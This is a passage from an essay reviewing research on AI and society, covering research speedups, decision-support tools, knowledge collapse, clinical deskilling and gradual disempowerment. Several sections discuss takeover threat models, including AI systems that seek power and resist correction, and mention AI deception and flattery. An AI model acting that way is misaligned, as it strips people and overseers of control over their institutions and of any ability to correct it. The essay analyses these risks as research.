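These results suggest that AI's judgement keeps pace with its other abilities where people can score the outcome, and falls behind where they can't. The comparison is imperfect because the models in Sherburn's test could learn from one experiment before choosing the next, while those in TASTE made a single choice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* also supports this. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. General ability doesn't guarantee useful work, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for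 an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

This imbalance could matter a great deal during a takeoff. Suppose AI makes scorable research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If nine-tenths of capabilities research is scorable but only half of safety research is, capabilities research speeds up about 5.3 times and safety research about 1.8 times. The shares are invented, but the direction of the gap is worrying because some of the most important safety questions concern future systems that nobody can test yet.

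### Building tools before the decisions arrive

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) propose a more modest programme that doesn't require wisdom to grow explosively. They want people to start now on building AI tools for reasoning, making deals and giving advice, so that they are in wide use by the time AI progress becomes very fast.

Their reason is that technology can speed up much more than human decisions can. They imagine the past century's discoveries happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If people didn't speed up too, it would be as if they had lived through the century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's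 COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice.

Different AI tools would help with different parts of a decision. A forecasting tool could estimate what would happen with and without a proposed law, and officials could check its record on earlier questions. A fact-finding tool could trace a claim back to the original data. An advisory tool could look for the weakest point in a plan before a minister announced it.

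A negotiation tool could find deals that people miss. Suppose two countries disagree about inspections and chip exports. For the first country, getting its way on inspections is worth 8 points and on exports 2. For the second, inspections are worth 3 and exports 7. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points. If the first country gets its way on inspections and the second on exports, the first gets 8 points and the second gets 7. Negotiators often hide their priorities for fear that the other side will exploit them, but each country could tell an AI mediator in confidence. Both would have to trust the mediator, and they would still need some way to check that the other side kept its promises.

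Organisations need time to learn when an AI tool is reliable. A government that first tries an AI adviser during a crisis won't know which of its recommendations to believe. Waiting for better models has an advantage, because a tool built today may soon be obsolete, but a government could start with routine decisions to build a track record and replace the underlying model later. Marchal and colleagues argue that trustworthy systems should demonstrate their competence and let people prove them wrong. That matters especially if many ministries use the same model, since they could all make the same mistake at once.

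### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment on AI and group decisions, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, in *Science*. They named their AI system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and rational discussion.

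More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, in small groups that considered divisive political questions. The process had several steps:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model wrote several possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose a winner by simulating a vote.
4. The participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

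The researchers also asked some participants to write statements for their groups as mediators. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The successful statements included minority criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas in a real negotiation they might lose money or power. More importantly, the study tested coordination and provides little evidence about wisdom. The system didn't check facts, so a group could have moved closer to agreement on a false belief.

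A later project worked with a real community in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky. In early 2025, about 8,000 residents voted on roughly 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. Finding this existing agreement is useful to a local government, but the participants were volunteers and didn't have to decide what to give up. Neither project resembles an agreement between rival AI companies or governments, where each side has a strong reason to cheat.

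### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

People could also give themselves more time to make good decisions by changing the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a related idea since 2023 under the name "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defence.

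Speeding up all research doesn't achieve this. Suppose somebody will be able to engineer a new disease in ten years, and scientists will invent a vaccine for it in eight but need another three to test and distribute it. The table shows what happens if AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster.

| Case | Disease possible | Vaccine invented | Vaccine in wide use | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
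| Research at today's pace | Year 10 | Year 8 | Year 11 | 1 year |
| Research ten times faster | Year 1 | Year 0.8 | Year 3.8 | 2.8 years |
| Same, with testing and distribution cut to six months | Year 1 | Year 0.8 | Year 1.3 | 0.3 years |

The acceleration makes the dangerous period almost three times as long, even though scientists still invent the vaccine first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. If designing a disease depends more on computation than testing a vaccine does, the real period could be longer. Governments could shorten it by building spare vaccine factories and agreeing on rules for emergency trials in advance.

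It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. Even TASTE, a test of safety judgement, met this objection on LessWrong, where a commenter said Anthropic could use it to improve its models' research judgement in general. The author replied that safety researchers would probably gain more from it, but accepted that better methods for training one kind of judgement might carry over to the other.

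Some protective technologies have much less of this problem. Air filters and mask stockpiles don't help anyone design a disease, and they work against diseases nobody has predicted. A government unsure which AI tools will favour defenders could start with those.

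## Human knowledge and skill eroding before superintelligence arrives

Human judgement could improve or decline before machine intelligence takes off. If AI answers most questions well, people may practise less, learn less and stop checking the answers. Superintelligence would then arrive in a society less able to understand or resist it. The Order assumption would be false in this case, because human abilities would have changed first.

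Three losses are easy to confuse:

- Loss of skill: a person does a task worse without AI than they did before they started using it. A student who never learned the task hasn't lost a skill, though the result may be just as bad.
- Decline of shared knowledge: a community's general knowledge goes out of date faster than people renew it.
- Loss of contestability: people can't find out whether an AI system's decision is wrong, or can't get it changed if it is.

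Individual skill, shared knowledge and the ability to challenge automated decisions can each decline without the others. A surgeon can get worse at an operation that textbooks still explain. Programmers can share less of what they learn while each solves problems faster. A highly skilled job applicant can't challenge a rejection if nobody will explain how the hiring software reached it. *Rationality Under AI Mediation*, a post that LessWrong rejected, calls a breakdown of this kind an "epistemic singularity" and places it before the computational singularity.

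### The knowledge-collapse model

The most developed theory of declining shared knowledge comes from economics. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. For example, an investor has to understand how bonds and shares work, and also how much risk they can take.

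People often acquire both kinds through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own system, but the solution might help many other developers. This benefit is a learning externality, because the engineer has little private reason to consider it. So even without AI, people put less effort into learning than would be best for everyone.

In the model, AI gives people accurate advice about their own situation, which replaces learning they would have done for their own benefit. They therefore make less effort to learn, and less general knowledge reaches everyone else. General knowledge, by contrast, encourages effort, because the more of it a community has, the more each person gains from studying their own situation.

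Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of people's errors. With their notation simplified, it changes from one group of people to the next as follows:

next X = 1 / (1/(X + P) + s)

P is the new public knowledge that the current group's effort produces, and s is how much the world changes before the next group arrives. If X is 4, P is 1 and s is 0.05, the next X is 1/(0.2 + 0.05) = 4, so learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI halves everyone's effort, P falls to 0.5 and X gradually falls to about 2.9. X then falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from effort and put in less.

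If the world didn't change, s would be zero and knowledge would never decline, however little effort people made. The danger is therefore greater in programming, where tools change every year, than in anatomy.

### The condition for collapse

Whether knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the elasticity is above 4, a community with very little general knowledge will lose the rest.

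The table shows why. Suppose a community has very little general knowledge and makes just enough effort to maintain it. Its knowledge then halves.

| Elasticity | Effort now needed, compared with before | Effort people now make, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 25% | 12.5% |

When the elasticity is 2, people make more effort than they need to and knowledge recovers, but at 6 they make too little, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

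When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate AI is. Below a critical accuracy, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. The amount it needs at the start rises as AI becomes more accurate. Above the critical accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge. People still get excellent advice about their own situation, but under the model's assumptions that advice is worthless without general knowledge.

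This trap cannot occur if the elasticity is below 4, but general knowledge still falls as AI gets more accurate. Beyond some level of accuracy, each further improvement leaves people worse off in the long run, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

The elasticity threshold of 4 depends on the details of the model and isn't a benchmark for real professions. If public knowledge grew only with the square root of effort, for example, the trap would require an elasticity above 8.

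### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

The paper proposes making AI's advice less accurate. A government would first suppress personalised AI recommendations until general knowledge recovered, then permanently cap their accuracy, in effect by adding random noise. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes this two-phase policy as necessary, but according to the paper, the first phase is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough.

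The case for the moratorium also leaves out any temporary harm it would cause, because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. If a 30-year ban caused thousands of wrong diagnoses, for example, they would not count against it.

The cap on accuracy would be hard to set. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by 25% would therefore set the cap above the actual collapse point.

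Helping people pool their knowledge looks like a better policy, since it always raises welfare in the model and doesn't require worse AI. But its protection against collapse grows slowly as more people share knowledge. In large communities, each tenfold increase in their number raises the collapse point by the same amount.

### Objections to the model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, July 2026) objects that the model fixes AI's own contribution to general knowledge at zero, although AI can produce such knowledge as well as use it. The paper gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system whose predicted protein structures add to what all biologists know.

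That is true only of the basic version. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a constant flow of new knowledge from AI, which doesn't grow as AI improves. General knowledge then never reaches zero, although more accurate AI still reduces it. If better AI also makes more discoveries, general knowledge could rise, and this part of the objection could overturn the result.

The model also treats everyone as identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want, and argues that adding these would change its main stability results. The equations partly support this, because a small group of people who kept learning regardless of the reward would have the same effect as a constant flow of knowledge from AI. General knowledge would then fall to a low level instead of zero.

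People might also use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi accept that if this happened widely, the central mechanism would fail.

They object that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. This doesn't undermine the mathematics, but it limits what anyone can conclude from it. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so their effort may respond much less to AI than that of people whose work nobody monitors. Without measurements, we can't use the model to tell whether any profession is close to collapse.

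The other objections do less damage to the result:

- The model has no place for new kinds of skill, such as working well with AI. This affects how much the loss of older knowledge matters, but not whether it happens.
- People had similar fears about writing, printing and the internet. This is a reason to be sceptical at first, but Kallel and El Louadi accept that agentic AI differs from earlier tools by replacing the reasoning itself.
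- No company wants to make its own product less accurate. This is a problem for the cap, but not for the theory behind it.

One of their proposed tests wouldn't work. They expect AI's advice to get worse as human knowledge declines, and call this the model's most distinctive prediction. But in the model's equations, AI's accuracy stays fixed while general knowledge disappears, so the model could be right even if AI kept giving good advice.

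Several of their other corrections apply only to popular summaries. The paper doesn't prove that AI is certain to destroy human knowledge or that more accurate AI is always worse, and Acemoglu's Nobel Prize doesn't make its assumptions more likely to be true. The phrase "knowledge collapse" also has an older meaning. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, it means that AI mostly produces ideas near the centre of what people know, so widespread reliance on it makes human understanding less rich.

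### Evidence from programmers and doctors

The clearest evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have moved some of these discussions to private chats or company websites. The site may also have already answered some of the missing questions, in which case little knowledge was lost.

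Evidence on individual skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that began using AI on some days but not others.

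The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the roughly three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

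A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

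| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, which is nearly as large as the Polish result.

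Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off when people stop using it. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues explain that doctors in the study maintained their unaided detection rates over three years, but that doctors may improve naturally over that long. This could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

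Other work offers thinner evidence. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise.

### Students who never acquire the skill

AI can also prevent people from learning in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot designed to protect learning.

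An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on practice problems, but 17% worse once they had to work without it. Students with the specially designed tutor did 127% better in practice, and the harm to their later work largely disappeared. The work students do with AI can therefore be a misleading measure of learning, since the ordinary chatbot improved that work while making the students worse at mathematics.

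The 2026 working paper "Faster Completion, Less Learning" raises the same concern. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian, one of the paper's researchers, who worries that "cognitive surrender" could spread from mathematics to writing and science.

### Checking and contesting AI decisions

Denton and colleagues point out that AI may erode the expertise people need to notice its mistakes. But people can also fail to notice mistakes without having lost any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In one trial, wrong advice misled doctors who had training in AI literacy. In another, doctors failed to benefit from good advice, scoring 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 when GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These trials measure how well people check AI now. Researchers would have to repeat the tests over several years to find out whether people are getting worse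 at it.

Some mistakes are invisible to any single user. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. A doctor who uses it for 20 patients a month would get an average of 1.6 errors instead of one, and would probably not notice the change. A hospital that uses it for 2,000 patients would get 160 errors instead of 100, but could notice the increase only if somebody collected the results. Sánchez describes a sepsis model whose poor performance across a whole group of patients went unnoticed in routine use.

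To contest a mistaken decision, a person has to notice the mistake, know that an AI made the decision, see the evidence behind it, and reach somebody with the authority to change it. A doctor can often overrule an AI directly, but a job applicant usually can't.

Results can improve even as people get worse at checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and people catch six, so four get through. A better AI makes two mistakes, but people have become careless and catch a tenth of them, so about two get through. If a faulty update then brings the AI back to ten mistakes, nine will get through. Losing the skill does no visible harm until the AI fails, so people will find it hard to justify paying to maintain it.

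### Short studies and long-run change

Nobody can extrapolate these studies' results over decades. If the Polish doctors' detection rate had kept falling by 6 points every three months, it would have reached zero within a year, which is absurd. A loss of skill might stop, reverse or continue slowly, and a study lasting a few months can't distinguish these possibilities. Kallel and El Louadi similarly say that effort may respond differently in the long run as professions change their norms and training.

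The studies' participants also limit how far the findings generalize. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they had learned their skills long before they used AI. Their results are weak evidence about doctors who will train with AI from the start and later have to teach others.

The time available for human skills to erode depends on the speed of takeoff. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027, a decline that takes a generation will come too late to matter. Faster declines, such as people becoming careless about checking AI's work, could still weaken human control during the takeoff. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, a generation of experts will have time to retire. That would be a serious problem for their account, because they expect supervising AI to become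 a growing share of people's work.

### What to protect now

The skills most worth protecting are those people would need if AI failed or they had to overrule it. Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve them, since the Polish doctors did so regularly and their detection rate still fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Hospitals could at least regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI and compare ways of maintaining that performance, such as having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

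Schools can act on stronger evidence, and could choose AI tutors that protect learning and judge them by how well students later do without help. AI developers could use the same standard. Denton and colleagues want developers to train models for people's long-term wellbeing as well as immediate satisfaction, because users may prefer a quick answer to one that teaches them something.

Shared knowledge depends on people publishing what they learn. Employers could give staff time to do this, and AI could make it easier by turning private solutions into clear public documentation. Kallel and El Louadi recommend supporting open repositories, professional bodies and universities, which individual countries can do without an international agreement. Keeping a variety of AI systems would also help. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found that when a single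 global system for combining people's knowledge replaces specialised ones, learning gets worse in at least one area.

To keep AI decisions contestable, organisations would have to store the evidence behind each decision where an independent reviewer could examine it. They would also have to employ people who understand the work well enough to judge an appeal, and give them the power to reverse the decision.

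## Gradual disempowerment through institutions that stop needing people

People can lose influence over their society even if they keep all their skills and no AI system tries to take control. In gradual disempowerment, economies, states and cultures come to depend less on people and therefore serve them less well. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version of an argument that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues first released in January of that year. In this account, the singularity model is wrong about the order of events, because institutions change while AI is still improving in small steps, and an intelligence explosion may never happen.

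The argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
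4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. A video app that earns money from attention, for example, could become much more addictive.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

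The most distinctive idea here is implicit alignment. Writers on AI usually use "alignment" for the goals of AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarises the idea as the claim that, to the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

### How being needed protects people

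Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on food, housing and entertainment. Companies that want this money have to make things people like. If AI did all the work, most demand might come from companies buying chips, electricity and land for more AI. A farmer who could earn $1 million a year growing food, or $3 million leasing the land for a data centre, would have a good reason to stop growing food.

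Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. If bad schools reduce people's earnings and spending by a quarter, the government loses $20. If it instead gets $95 from taxes on AI companies' profits and only $5 from people, it loses $1.25. Voters could still punish the government for bad schools, but it would have almost no financial reason to improve them.

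Soldiers and police can also refuse to attack a crowd. A government with machines for this work would not need their consent.

Cultures need people to sustain them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. A movement that tells its followers to stop working and eating will soon run out of money and members. But AI systems could keep producing persuasive material for such a movement no matter how badly its human followers were doing.

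### How pressure spreads

A government that depends on AI companies for revenue will hesitate to restrict them, and the companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying. Looser rules let AI replace more workers, who then depend on government payments. If people also get most of their news and companionship from AI, and know less and less about the work it does, they may come to see it as normal to hand over more decisions. They then vote for fewer restrictions, which lets AI replace still more workers.

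But links between institutions can also preserve human influence. Tom Davidson asks, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), why the three domains wouldn't keep one another in good condition, since they start that way. Voters could make the government tax AI companies and distribute the money, and companies and media would then have to please the people spending it. A coauthor of the original paper replied that the feedback could easily go the other way. Both are possible, so the fifth claim explains how a drift could speed up but not why it would start.

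### Becoming richer while losing influence

Disempowerment is relative when people control a smaller share of the world's resources and decisions, though they may be better off than before, and absolute when they can no longer secure what they need.

If the economy grows a thousandfold and people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%, they are ten times richer, and few would complain. But if land and energy then become twenty times as expensive, their income buys only half as much of either as it did at the start.

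David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects something like this sequence. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes a long and possibly pleasant period in which people live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when some basic resource runs short. Other people or AI systems might then call it "criminally decadent" to use an acre of land and its sunlight to support a few humans when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

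Relative disempowerment is much easier to predict than absolute disempowerment. A very rich civilisation could keep everyone alive for a tiny fraction of its income, so Duvenaud has to explain why nobody would choose to pay. Competition for resources might be the reason, but only after a great deal of growth.

### Takeovers by AI and by people

Gradual disempowerment can end in the same place as a sudden takeover, but it gets there differently.

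| Account | Who ends up in control | How it happens | Does it require AI that disobeys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own | The systems seek power and resist correction | Yes |
| Human power grab | A few people | They deliberately use AI to take over a state or company | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no person at all | Companies, voters and officials hand over one decision at a time because it pays | Disputed |

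The accounts also overlap. A population that has lost its influence will find it harder to stop a coup, and an AI system that wants power could wait while people hand it over.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a gradual AI catastrophe before Kulveit and colleagues did. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligence seizing control, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

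Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

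In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads through the connections between those parts. No system has to be superintelligent or seek power. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, a single system affects every part of society at once.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but economies recovered within a few years, so the claim that society could not recover needs separate support.

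Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Networks of regulators could watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These networks would need to know how much damage is too much, a question Kasirzadeh leaves for later work.

Kasirzadeh describes institutions that become fragile and stop working, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work better than ever, but for purposes other than people's. Backup power stations and secure networks would help a great deal against the first failure but do little about the second.

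### Whether faithful AI would prevent the drift

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He grants that governments may neglect citizens whose work they don't need. But he sees no reason why the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control too, since their AI would warn them if it were truthful, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

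Kulveit replied that it matters what "aligned" means. In his view, AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" would not be enough, but AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection might be. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that disempowerment is the expected default even if AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people will keep voluntarily giving it more power.

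The dispute is partly about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve the state as an institution, with officials merely approving what it proposes. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would have moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't carry out the state's formal duty to protect its people.

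Competition might stop them from changing course. Another co-author gives the example of a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who refuses such deals may lose to rivals who accept them. Davidson replies that the leader could choose an AI that represents human interests, so the scenario still depends on misalignment. The co-author answers that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition would push people towards unsafe AI even if they knew how to build safe AI.

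Davidson himself built a stronger version of the argument, in which about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs use AI that doesn't seek power but often follows preferences of its own. The blocs would like to agree to stop, but one country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its training data and code, and neither country will allow an unverified foreign AI to do that. Davidson found this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could work on fixing the misalignment in the meantime.

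Davidson is probably right that disempowering everyone requires AI that fails to serve its owners in some way. But even perfectly faithful AI could disempower most people, since it would serve the people and institutions that own it. Most people would also lose an old protection, because faithful AI would carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

If people can't earn wages, they might keep their influence by owning capital. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People could let AI invest for them and stay as rich relative to the machine economy as they were at the start.

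This works only for people who own something and can invest it as profitably as anyone else. If the economy grows by 30% a year and someone's $50,000 of savings keeps pace, they have about $690,000 after ten years. If their savings grow by only 20% a year, they have about $310,000, which makes them six times richer but cuts their share of the economy by more than half. A commenter answering for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025. Others objected that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would concentrate wealth among well-connected humans rather than transfer it to machines.

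Kulveit replies more broadly that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but in a fully automated economy they would have no other source of income.

Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections but largely missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kulveit also cite kings who became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was driven out, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The aristocracy is a better precedent for a slow loss of influence, although its members stayed alive and mostly comfortable.

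Redistribution would help people who own nothing. Davidson suggests taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have a permanent income without the government having to approve it every year. This seems much safer than an annual payment, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still change the law.

Votes are the obvious defence against that. Duvenaud fears that competition with other countries would leave elected governments little choice, and that they would see millions of unemployed people with time to protest as a threat. He also expects groups living on a fixed pool of public money to fight over it, though he accepts that they could unite to demand a larger pool.

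Some evidence suggests that people can keep political influence without working. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote in large numbers. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it discovered its oil, and has since used much of the revenue for its citizens. But neither case is a full test, because pensioners have working relatives and Norway still needs its workforce. No government has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's labour.

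Davidson argues that people with money would decide what culture AI produces, because producers need customers. Kulveit replies that culture also shapes what customers want. His example is anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence some of the world's richest people. A commenter suggests that if a small amount of content is enough to saturate people's attention, groups defending human interests might still compete successfully with only 1% of the content budget.

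### The falling share of income that goes to workers

Kulveit and colleagues use labour's share of economic output, which they put at about 60%, as one sign of how much the economy depends on people. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share is below half.

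The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that labour's share has fallen by ten percentage points since the earlier one was published. The 49.6% leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, whereas broad measures include an estimate of it. If employees earn $50 of every $100 and self-employed people earn another $8 from their work, the first method gives 50% and the second 58%. The total used also affects the share. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides labour compensation by the output of nonfarm businesses alone, which excludes government.

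A single series is a better guide to the trend. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure of the labor share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second. The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the decline started in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr covered in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), so it began two decades before companies could use generative AI. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decline to automation in general, globalisation and weaker unions.

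AI can also lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. If chip makers and cloud companies earn huge profits from the data-centre boom, total income rises faster than pay. For example, if total income grows from $100 to $110 while pay grows from $50 to $54, workers' share falls from 50% to 49% even though they earn 8% more. Most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so this explanation is more plausible at present than mass replacement. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr also considers the possibility that AI will make workers more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes most.

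The figures are therefore consistent with the start of gradual disempowerment, but also with several older explanations. The evidence would be much stronger if labour's share fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, and if those industries kept growing while employing fewer people.

People's share of income is an imperfect measure of their influence. Workers whose pay is 5% of a port's costs can still close it by striking if nobody else can do their jobs. Implicit alignment depends on whether an institution could operate without people, so it could disappear at a port that still pays its workers well.

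### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence in each domain, and Duvenaud mentions a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people. They propose strengthening people's influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. They also want research on how to keep society as a whole, as well as each AI system, aligned with human interests.

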